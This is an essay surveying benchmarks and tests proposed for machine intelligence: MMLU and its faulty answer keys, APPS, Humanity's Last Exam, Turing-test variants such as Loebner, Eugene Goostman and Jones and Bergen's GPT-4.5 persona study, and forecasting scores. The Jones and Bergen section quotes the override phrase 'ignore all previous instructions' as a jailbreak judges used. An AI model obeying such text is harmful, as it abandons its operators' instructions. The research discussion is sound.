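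The better evidence is what the successful systems could not do. A person who understands the trophy sentence can use the same knowledge to pack a box, follow a film in which somebody packs one, or program a robot to do it. Kocijan and colleagues saw no sign that solving the sentence gave a model these abilities, and models that chose the right answer often couldn't pick the right explanation for it. This fairly described systems up to about 2022. Later language models explain such sentences well, so testing their common sense requires something other than the schemas.

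### SAT mathematics and APPS

The mathematics section of the SAT has a much better human baseline than WinoGrande, because huge numbers of students take it every year. It is scored from 200 to 800, and the 75th percentile, which Aguirre's condition requires, was 600 in 2016. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 scored 590 and its successor, GPT-4, scored 700, or about the 89th percentile. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are far harder than anything in the SAT. The remaining part of Aguirre's condition is mostly the limit on SAT exams in the training data.

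APPS tests whether a model can write working programs. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) describes 10,000 problems from programming websites, ranging from introductory to university competition level, with half used for testing. The model reads a problem in ordinary English, about 300 words long on average, and writes a complete program. A computer runs the program on test cases, about 21 per problem on average, and checks the output. The program must also run fast enough. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, notes that Codex often found a correct method that was too slow to pass.

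The dataset includes more than 230,000 solutions by human programmers. These show that people can solve the problems, but not how many a typical programmer would get right at the first attempt, so Barnett's 90% is hard to compare with human performance. Early models scored far below 90%. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 solved 28.1% of interview-level problems and GPT-4 solved 55.0%, both using CodeChain, a method in which the model repeatedly revises its own code.

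Developers of the strongest models now rarely publish APPS scores, so it is unclear whether or when one passed 90%. Indirect evidence suggests that the models have the skill. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that its models had solved all 12 problems from that year's world finals of the main university programming contest, 11 of them on the first submission. These problems are harder than the level Barnett specified, but solving 12 of them doesn't guarantee a score of 90% on thousands of others, some of which may have faulty test cases.

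### MMLU and its human baselines

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) because models were beating older language tests within about a year. They wanted to measure what a model had learned from its general training, across subjects that people have to study. Students collected 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice papers for medical licensing and graduate admission. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%. Every subject has at least 100 test questions, and the subjects range in difficulty from elementary mathematics to professional law.

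The test has two human baselines. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real candidates where they had exam results and an educated guess where they didn't. Barnett's required average of 90% almost matches this estimate, which describes a panel with a top candidate for every subject rather than any one person.

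GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, with subject scores ranging from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, barely above chance. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports 67.6% for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, above the 63.4% that experts had forecast for June 2023. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. By then the leading models' scores were too high for the test to distinguish well between them, and mistakes in the answer key accounted for some of the remaining gap to 100%.

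### When the answer key is wrong

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions from each of the test's 57 subjects. From this sample they estimated that 6.49% of all the test's questions are faulty. Some questions are unclear, some have no correct option or more than one, and for 1.42% the key gives the wrong answer. The errors are unevenly spread across subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had some fault and 33 had the wrong key.

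Barnett's older criteria required at least 75% in every subject. A system that knows the true answer to every question would fail on the virology sample, because wrong answer keys would lose it 33 marks and leave it with at most 67%. The table gives this maximum score for several subjects, along with a more pessimistic score for a system that gets no credit for any faulty question.

| Subject | Wrong keys | Ceiling if only wrong keys cost marks | Score if every faulty question costs a mark |
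|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 33% | 67% | 43% |
| College chemistry | 21% | 79% | 75% |
| Logical fallacies | 3% | 97% | 74% |
| Professional law | 2% | 98% | 82% |
| Whole test | 1.4% | 98.6% | 93.5% |

A real system's score would usually fall between those in the last two columns, because it would get some of the unclear questions right by luck. The scores of ten leading models fit this pattern, ranging from 86% to 93% on the virology questions without faults but from 55% to 60% on all 100.

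The full virology test has 166 questions, and the 66 that nobody checked might have a lower error rate. A system needs 125 correct answers to reach 75%, so it can lose at most 41 questions to wrong keys. The checked sample already contains 33 wrong keys, which leaves room for eight more, but at the same error rate the unchecked questions would contain about 22. College chemistry is nearly as bad. A system that lost only the faulty questions there would score exactly 75%, and one mistake of its own would put it below that.

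The rule therefore excluded almost any system that answered virology questions correctly, however much it knew. To pass on the sample, a system would have to reproduce at least eight of the key's wrong answers, most likely because it had seen the key during training. The rule was meant to detect gaps in knowledge, but it would have favoured contaminated systems. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones in professional law and formal logic, and they suggest memorisation as a possible cause.

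Barnett's newer rule drops that minimum, so an honest system can make up in other subjects for marks lost in virology and still pass. But if it loses a mark on every faulty question, it needs about 96% on the sound ones to average 90% overall. Correcting the answer key and keeping the minimum would have been better.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known successor to MMLU is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025. Hendrycks also helped lead this project. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote questions at the edge of their own fields. The final version has 2,500 questions, most of which ask for a short exact answer instead of a choice from a list. The organisers tried each proposed question on leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed.

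Every model the organisers tested at the release scored below 10%. The selection process made low scores almost inevitable, so they are a poor measure of how far AI was from expert knowledge. Later results are more informative because the organisers had not chosen the questions to defeat the newer models. Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, both without search or other tools.

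Choosing questions that models get wrong keeps hard questions, but it also keeps easy ones with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers those correctly is marked wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicts about 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's organisers reviewed a similar set of questions and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. At either rate, it would be very hard for a model to meet a rule like "90% in every subject" by giving correct answers.

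Humanity's Last Exam, like Metaculus' graduate-student exam, is flawed as a definition of general intelligence because nearly everyone would fail it, including most of the people who wrote the questions. It is still useful for comparing models whose MMLU scores are too close to the maximum to tell them apart.

### Was the test too easy, or did the bar move?

Kocijan and colleagues argue that machines solved the schemas because the schemas were easier than their designers had believed. A sceptic could reply that the designers changed their minds only after a machine passed. In 2012 they wrote that a program that gave the right answers would very probably be showing behaviour we would call thinking in a person, and that statistical methods were acceptable if they worked. Ten years later, after statistical methods had worked, they denied that the result showed common sense. MMLU is open to a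 similar complaint. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that to succeed a model should develop "expert-level problem solving ability", but when models reached the estimated expert score, researchers responded with a harder exam.

The complaint about MMLU is weak, because introducing a harder test doesn't make passing an easier one count for less. Once most leading models score around 90% on a test, it can't rank them, and researchers need a new one whether or not the old one measured the right thing.

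The complaint about the schemas is stronger, though the 2012 text was less permissive than "so be it" suggests. Levesque and colleagues also wrote there that a system using statistics alone, with no world knowledge or anything like reasoning, would not be "conforming to the spirit of the test". Other people had objected before any machine came close to passing, so they can't be accused of changing the standard afterward. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one narrow kind of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding. Two months later the language researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably solve it.

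Hofstadter was mostly right about the systems of 2019. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on WinoGrande could choose between two nouns, but it couldn't discuss the trophy or say what to do about the suitcase. For that model, the test was easier than its designers had thought. Later systems with the same score don't necessarily have the same limits. If a current assistant and the 2019 model both scored 90%, a few follow-up questions would distinguish them. Kocijan and colleagues now recommend this kind of open-ended questioning, although it is much harder to mark and Levesque invented the schemas largely to avoid it.

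## Conversation and the versions of the Turing test

Turing tests rely on open-ended questioning, but the name covers both a five-minute chat with a volunteer who knows little about AI and a two-hour interrogation by specialists. A system could pass one and fail the other, so a claim to have passed "the Turing test" means little without details such as the test's length and the judges' expertise.

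### Turing's party game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game instead of trying to define thinking. He thought that studying how people use the word would turn the question into an opinion poll. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and exchange typed messages with an interrogator, who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before.

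This gives the game a human baseline that most later versions drop. If interrogators mistake the man for the woman 30% of the time, a machine that fools them equally often has done as well as the man, even though they usually identify it correctly. In the modern version, the machine competes with a person who is also trying to seem human, and the usual standard is that judges do no better than chance.

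Typing hides the players' voices and appearance, so the game tests only what they can put into words, but the questions can still cover many subjects. In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a move in a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer to the sum comes after about 30 seconds and is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't mention the mistake, which may have been his own, but a machine that always answered instantly and correctly would reveal that it wasn't human.

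Turing saw that this made the game unfair to machines. A man who tried to pass as a computer would be given away at once by his poor arithmetic, and a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well anyway. He therefore treated passing as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary.

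Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. Contest organisers later turned this into a pass mark, under which a machine passes by fooling 30% of judges. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, objects in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) that Turing was predicting success at something much easier than the full test. The 1950 paper supports Shieber, since Turing presents the figure as a belief about the future, not as a criterion. Turing also never says how long a proper test should last or who should judge it.

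### What judges responded to in the Loebner contests

Hugh Loebner, a New York maker of theatre equipment, funded a prize that put the idea into practice. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, describes the first contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991, where he was a referee. The organisers knew that no program could pass as human in unrestricted conversation, so they limited each one to a single topic and banned "trickery or guile" by the judges. They recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement. The judges compared the programs with people called confederates. Equipment failures left six programs and two confederates, and each judge had about seven minutes with each of the eight.

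The judges made 60 decisions about programs and got eight wrong. In five of those eight, they mistook the winning program for a person. Its chosen topic was "whimsical conversation", so its nonsense seemed to fit. Shieber compares it to PARRY, a 1970s program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling PARRY's transcripts from those of real patients, because they expected paranoid people to give evasive or irrelevant answers. Joseph Weizenbaum parodied the experiment by proposing a typewriter with no computer attached as a model of a patient who never responds.

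In the 1960s, Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that turned users' statements into questions and filled the gaps with stock phrases. People who talked to it often credited it with understanding, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect.

Judges also mistake people for machines, an error called the confederate effect. In 1991 three judges took Cynthia Clay, a confederate who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know so much about him. At the 2003 contest, each of the two confederates was considered definitely a machine by at least two judges. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* gives transcripts of similar errors from tests at Bletchley Park in 2012. *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests* reports that some judges who later published a paper about the 2008 Loebner contest had been right in fewer than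 56% of their identifications and had not realised it.

A test's scoring should account for judges who mistake people for machines. If judges take real people for machines 20% of the time, a program that they identify as a machine 20% of the time does as well as a person. *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a pass rule that compares how often judges identify the AI against a false-positive baseline. It also requires fresh questions and judges each time, and bans fine-tuning for the test.

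The Loebner rules were simpler. Each year the most humanlike program won a bronze medal, however poor the entries were. To win the silver medal, the standard in Aguirre's Metaculus question, a program had to fool judges who compared it directly with a human. Under the 2010 rules, which *David Levy Winner of 2009 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence* (2009) reproduces, it had to fool at least half of a panel of four or more judges, and more judges than any other entry did. The gold medal, worth $100,000 according to University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize*, was for a machine whose responses nobody could distinguish from a human's in a test that added sound and images to the text.

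Four judges are a very small sample for a test that requires fooling half of them. A program that judges can't tell from a person has a 50% chance of fooling each one, so it will fool at least two of the four only 69% of the time. A program with a 30% chance of fooling each judge will fool at least two 35% of the time. A weak program that entered every year could therefore win by luck.

TechNewsWorld reported that a program called Elbot convinced a quarter of the Loebner Prize judges that it was human in 2008, but no program fooled any of them in 2009. One judge that year wrote that he and the others could tell the people from the programs after a turn or two, because people changed the subject unpredictably, coped with sentence fragments, and made and corrected typing errors. The contest ended in 2019 with its silver and gold medals unclaimed.

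### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, announced that a program had passed Turing's test for the first time. The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa who spoke English as a second language. In tests at the Royal Society in London, 30 judges each conversed with a hidden human and a hidden machine at the same time, and a third of the judges failed to identify Eugene Goostman as a machine.

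The announcement relied on the 30% pass mark. It also counted judges as fooled if they could not say for certain which was the machine, as Warwick and Shah did when they later analysed the transcripts. That is a reasonable reading of Turing's phrase "the right identification", but it makes the test easier to pass, because a machine only has to leave judges unsure.

Shieber had several complaints. Judges had five minutes in total for both conversations, which one judge estimated was enough for four or five exchanges with each partner. They still identified the machine almost 70% of the time. The program also used ELIZA's old methods. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" It gave the same answer for an ant. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it said it couldn't choose and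 asked where he came from.

The program's persona, an invented teenage boy, was better designed than its conversation. A judge who expects a teenager with limited English will forgive wrong answers, odd grammar and sudden changes of subject, much as the psychiatrists forgave PARRY. In their paper on the same tests, Warwick and Shah were interested in how fallible people are at deciding whether they are talking to a machine. Their results are good evidence that people make this mistake, but poor evidence about the program's intelligence.

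### GPT-4.5 and the 19-year-old

The best test of language models so far avoids many of these problems. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at their university in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each judge chatted with another participant and an AI system in side-by-side windows for five minutes, then chose which one was human. Both had instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the software delayed the AI's replies to imitate reading, thinking and typing.

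Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMA-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, with two prompts. The plain prompt gave each model the rules, some recent news, and the goal of convincing the judge. In the persona prompt, they also told the model to act as a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and doesn't try very hard. The prompt's other instructions were to keep most replies under five words, leave out apostrophes and full stops, and not pretend to know much about the world. They picked this prompt because it did best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. As controls, they added ELIZA and an older model, GPT-4o, which got the plain prompt.

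The table gives the share of games in which the judge chose the AI as the human, over 1,023 games in total.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

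Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which is surprising because judges who could not tell the model from a person would choose it half the time. So they did notice a difference, but took it as a sign of humanity. A judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. It is hard to call this result a failure by the model, but the model wasn't quite indistinguishable from a person.

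Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if the share of games it wins is not significantly below 50%, which makes it easier to pass in a small experiment. Among the Prolific workers, GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt won only 42% of its 76 games, but this was not significantly below 50%. The same 42% over about 110 games would have counted as a fail. ELIZA's low scores reduce this concern because they show that judges were not just guessing. The concern does not apply to GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, which scored well above 50% with both groups.

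The direct comparison also makes this a harder test than earlier ones. In Jones and Bergen's previous experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), judges talked to one partner at a time and called GPT-4 human 54% of the time. They could compare each partner only with their own idea of how people chat. Judges who could compare older language models with a real person identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

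ELIZA's 23% success rate suggests that the 30% pass mark is a weak standard. Among the Prolific workers, ELIZA reached 27%. A program with that success rate would fool ten or more judges out of 30, as Goostman did, about 29% of the time by chance. Jones and Bergen found that many people who chose ELIZA as the human did so because of their assumptions about how AI behaves, rather than because the program impressed them. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

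Most judges did not test their partners' abilities. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They explained their choices mostly by style and the flow of the conversation. The methods that worked best were uncommon. Judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see the reaction, or used a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to override a model's prompt. They also did well when they chose the partner who lacked knowledge that any AI would have. The judge who rejected the Shakespeare enthusiast in 1991 used similar reasoning, but it did not yet work with the programs of that time.

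Jones and Bergen deny that the persona succeeded through tricks alone, because in every game the model had to seem more human than an actual person. This reply would be stronger if the person had had more opportunity to show what people can do. The median game had eight messages over 4.2 minutes, and nobody earned a bonus for winning. A terse teenager who isn't trying very hard is probably easy to imitate under those conditions, and the real participants may well have been terse too.

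If four judges like these had applied the Loebner silver rule, GPT-4.5 with its persona would have fooled at least two of them 94% of the time. This looks close to the test in Aguirre's question, although Loebner judges in some years had more than 20 minutes. However, Metaculus forecasters don't equate that standard with AGI. A small group of them estimated a gap of about 1.3 years between passing the silver test and the arrival of AGI.

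### Two hours, and judges who know what to look for

In 2002, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author of books about the future of AI, and Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, made a bet on a longer version of the test. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, under which Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. Three judges each interview the computer and three human "foils" by text for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The foils must be strangers to the judges. The computer and the foils may invent life stories, so the computer can answer questions about human experiences it has never had.

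The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the foils.

The ranking is the harder part. Suppose the judges can't tell the candidates apart and each names one of the four at random as the machine. The computer then has a three-in-four chance of not being named by any given judge, and an 84% chance of not being named by at least two. But if the judges also rank the candidates at random, it will finish in the top half only somewhat more than half the time, even with ties counting in its favour. So even a perfect imitation could easily fail. The rules call for at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer must pass, which leaves that decision to a committee on which each side has a representative.

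According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil did not claim the $20,000 stake when the program Goostman appeared. He talked to it, found it lacking, and expected a long period of dubious claims.

Barnett's newer Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), sets a stricter test. "Long" means at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that all the judges and confederates have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges try their best to identify the machine and the confederates try their best to prove that they are human. The test may use any medium that allows conversation in ordinary language. Jones and Bergen's experiment was adversarial in roughly this sense, but neither long nor informed.

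The pass rule is much less strict than the conditions. At least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the confederates. With five confederates, 20% is one person, so a judge counts in the AI's favour unless she ranks it below all five. Judges who couldn't tell the AI from the confederates would be equally likely to rank it in any of the six places, so about 83% of them would rank it above at least one person, and the rule requires only 50%. The AI could pass even if half the judges correctly ranked it as the least human of the six, which is three times the rate expected from guessing.

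The margin depends on the number of confederates, which the rule leaves open.

| Confederates | How many the AI must outrank | Judges who would rank it that high if they could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% |
| 6 | 2 | 71% |
| 10 | 2 | 82% |

The organiser can make the test much easier by inviting more confederates. If there are ten judges and their verdicts are independent, an AI that nobody can distinguish from a person passes 62% of the time against one confederate and more than 99% of the time against five. Against five, even an AI that each judge has a 50% chance of ranking last passes 62% of the time.

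Barnett may have intended some leniency. Some people are less convincing than others, as the confederate effect shows, so a machine that seems more human than the least convincing fifth of experts is arguably within the human range. But indistinguishability is a stricter standard, and anyone who reads only the question's title will probably assume it applies.

The length of the test and the expertise of the judges could easily matter more than the pass rule. Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of exposing the machine in each minute. Her chance of having exposed it is 23% after five minutes and 99.8% after two hours. Real chances won't be equal or independent, since a judge who has failed for an hour may not know what else to try. Experts, though, are likely to start with the bizarre remarks and jailbreaks that ordinary judges seldom used. Jones and Bergen found that people who study language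 models or use chatbots every day did no better than others. This is slight evidence against the value of expertise, but those people had only five minutes, and the experiment did not recruit specialists as a group. Jones and Bergen list longer tests and expert judges as future work.

In October 2025 the Metaculus forecast, based on 175 forecasters, was that an AI would pass Barnett's test on 10 May 2029. On a separate Metaculus question, forecasters gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the Kurzweil-Kapor test before 2030.

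### A test with no disguise

In a New Year letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that does not require an AI to imitate a human. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls while receiving feedback. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

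Ng argues that the Loebner contests rewarded programs for faking typing errors, while AI developers mostly want systems that do useful work. His version of the test keeps the judge's freedom to choose the job, which he thinks is the most valuable feature of Turing's game. Developers can't tune their models to a job that a judge hasn't yet invented, as they do, at least indirectly, with published benchmarks.

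Ng's test is close to Nilsson's employment test, but it uses a surprise job instead of a long list of jobs. It also doesn't penalize a machine for being faster or more knowledgeable than a person, which removes the unfairness that worried Turing. But one job is a small sample of the work that people do. Ng also doesn't specify how many jobs or judges a test needs, or how to measure "as well as", so forecasters could not use his letter as it stands to settle a bet.

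| Version | Length | Judges | Human comparison | Medium | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast | 5 minutes | Average interrogators | A man or a woman | Typed text | None, but he expected at most 70% correct identification |
| Loebner silver medal (2010 rules) | Varied between contests | At least four | At least four people | Text | Fool half the judges, and more than any rival program |
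| Kurzweil-Kapor | 2 hours per interview | Three | Three strangers | Text | Fool two judges and match two of the three people in rank |
| Barnett | At least 2 hours | AI experts | AI experts | Any that allows conversation | Half the judges rate it above a fifth of the people |
| Ng | Several days | Whoever designs the work | Skilled professionals | A computer with internet access | Do the work as well as a skilled human |

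In another variant, which Edward Feigenbaum proposed, the machine has to match a specialist in one field rather than an ordinary person.

### From indistinguishable to intelligent

Even a perfect score in one of these tests doesn't show that a machine is intelligent without some further argument. Shieber reconstructs Turing's as a syllogism, which one can spell out like this:

1. People show that they are intelligent by the way they converse, and we are right to accept this as sufficient evidence.
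2. If some behaviour is sufficient evidence of intelligence in a person, the same behaviour is sufficient evidence in a machine.
3. Good judges who can ask anything cannot tell this machine's conversation from a person's.
4. So we should accept that this machine is intelligent.

The experiments test only whether judges can tell the human from the machine. GPT-4.5's result shows that ordinary people usually can't do this in a short chat when the model plays a teenager. Turing's argument requires the much stronger claim that skilled judges with enough time couldn't do it either.

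Turing defended relying on conversation by pointing out that we have no direct access to anyone else's mind. We accept that other people think because of how they behave, so it would be arbitrary to demand more from a machine. But we usually know more about people than their conversation. Everyone we have met who could discuss a film could also find the way home and learn a simple game, so we can infer a lot about what else a stranger can do from a few minutes of talk. That link may not hold for a machine, a point Davis also made about exams.

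The philosopher Ned Block, who was also a referee at the 1991 contest, argued that two systems can behave the same way without being equally intelligent. In 1981 he imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length, say an hour, all of which programmers have written in advance. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as its programmers could, but only by looking up lines they had written. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

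One objection is that nobody could build this machine. Suppose the judge has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn. A conversation in which the judge sends 100 messages can then go 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, different ways, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This did not worry Block, because his machine is logically possible and a single possible counterexample refutes a definition. He is right, so intelligence cannot simply be the ability to pass a Turing test.

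The possibility of a lookup table does much less to undermine the claim that a pass is evidence of intelligence. The philosopher James Moor, whom Shieber cites, defended the test as a source of evidence for an inductive argument about a machine, not as a definition. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely an unintelligent machine is to pass in practice, and a lookup table for a long conversation would be too large to store. A table for a short test might not be. If the judge sends only four messages and has 1,000 choices for each, there are a trillion possible conversations, which existing computers could store. The figure of 1,000 is far too low for free conversation, but the example shows why a two-hour test gives stronger evidence than a five-minute one even when the judges are equally good.

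The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that the test has a different fault, because only something that had lived a human life could pass it. A judge could ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the surname of a glamorous film star. People answer such questions using half-conscious associations between sounds, words and experiences, so French called the questions subcognitive. The judge could ask a large group of people the same questions beforehand and check which candidate's ratings were closer to the average. An intelligent machine without those associations would fail. French compared the Turing test to a test of flight that only seagulls can pass, which helicopters would fail.

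French thought that nobody could separate subcognitive questions from the rest in order to ban them, because ordinary questions rely on the same associations. A defender of Turing can accept most of this, since Turing never claimed that all intelligent machines would pass. French's argument shows that failing the test proves little, but doesn't settle whether passing it proves intelligence. It also looks less decisive now than in 1990. French assumed that a machine would need a body and a childhood to acquire human associations, whereas language models learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who had both. A model trained on thousands of brand names and film credits may well rate "Flugly" poorly as a name for the same reasons that people do.

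The results for GPT-4.5 support the more general part of French's complaint. Judges chose it over a real person 36% of the time with the plain prompt and 73% of the time when Jones and Bergen told it to play the 19-year-old, leave out apostrophes and show less knowledge of the world. The model was the same in both cases, so its intelligence can't explain the difference.

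## Prediction and agreement with experts

Several proposed definitions of machine intelligence use expert-matching tests, which compare a system with specialists instead of ordinary people, because specialists are harder to imitate by acting alone. A machine can imitate a 19-year-old while being vague about almost everything, but it has to know some astrophysics to imitate an astrophysicist. "Matching" can mean that the system is indistinguishable from an expert, that it agrees with experts, or that it predicts outcomes as accurately as they do.

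Suppose an economist and a computer model each forecast three events.

| Event | Expert's forecast | Model's forecast | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The central bank cuts interest rates in June | 90% | 80% | Yes |
| The government falls this year | 10% | 20% | No |
| The ceasefire lasts until December | 40% | 70% | Yes |

The model disagrees with the expert about the ceasefire and turns out to be right, so it does well on accuracy but badly on agreement. A second program that copied the expert's numbers would agree with her perfectly and repeat her mistake about the ceasefire. A judge could also tell the model from the expert immediately if the model produced each forecast in ten seconds with forty pages of statistics attached.

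### Feigenbaum's test

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, spent much of his career building expert systems, programs that used a large store of knowledge about one narrow field to rival human specialists in it. None of them could have passed a Turing test. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (2003) argued that Turing's game mostly tests the breadth of a machine's knowledge. He wanted a game that tested the quality of its reasoning, "that which distinguishes the Einstein from you and me".

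The organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the computer competes with a member of the US National Academies, and another member from the same field is the judge. Without knowing which player is which, the judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as she might with a colleague, and then tries to pick out the computer. Organisers may let everyone write in the jargon of the field, so that poor everyday English doesn't give the computer away. The computer passes if the judge in at least one of the three fields can't reliably tell it from the scientist.

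This rule lets a program pass if it knows molecular biology and nothing else, so passing can't be sufficient for general intelligence. The rule still makes sense for a research goal, and Feigenbaum expected that for a long time AI would consist of "partially intelligent" programs.

The test must also define "reliably" numerically. Suppose judges pick out the computer 80% of the time and play ten rounds in each field. To do better than chance at the usual 5% significance level, they must be right in at least nine rounds. They would do this in a given field only 38% of the time, and in all three only 5% of the time, so the computer would pass 95% of the time even though judges usually recognise it. Feigenbaum suggested repeating the game with different pairs of scientists, and a hundred rounds per field would solve the problem, but the organisers would need to find enough Academy members with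 the time.

An "ultraintelligent" computer could also fail. Feigenbaum pointed out that it would be easy to tell from the scientist, because it would offer sound theories that no human had yet reached.

### Agreeing with which experts?

Testers sometimes compare a system's answers with experts' answers because nobody knows the right ones yet. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, compares forecasts by three companies' AI systems with those of experts and Metaculus users in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). Until the outcomes are known, readers can see only how closely the forecasts agree. Close agreement may mean that the systems reason well, or that they draw on the same news coverage as the experts and repeat the same mistakes.

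It also matters who counts as an expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many topics. On the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The result comes from a small set of questions, but it suggests that knowing a subject and predicting events in it are fairly different skills.

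### The Brier score

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. If f is the forecast, as a number from 0 to 1, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one question is (f − o)². The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better. The economist's three forecasts score as follows:

- interest rates: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- government: (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01
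- ceasefire: (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36

The economist's average is 0.127. The model's scores are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.09, which average 0.057. She was closer on two of the three questions but did worse overall, because squaring the errors gives large misses much more weight.

Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a proposal for a forecasting benchmark, notes that picking probabilities at random gives a worse score of about 0.333.

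A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she thinks an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Her expected score is worse if she exaggerates and says 100% (0.30) or plays safe and says 50% (0.25).

The score also depends on the mix of questions. If the answer to four-fifths of them is "no", a program that always gives "yes" a 20% probability scores 0.16 without reading any of the questions.

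### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Forecasting appeals to people who want to define or measure intelligence because nobody knows the answers when the test takes place, so they can't leak into training data as the answers to exams like MMLU have. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark made entirely of questions about the future. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software writes its "dataset" questions from templates, asking for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. In the original design, AI developers received 1,000 questions every two weeks and had 24 hours to submit forecasts, which was too little time to answer by hand.

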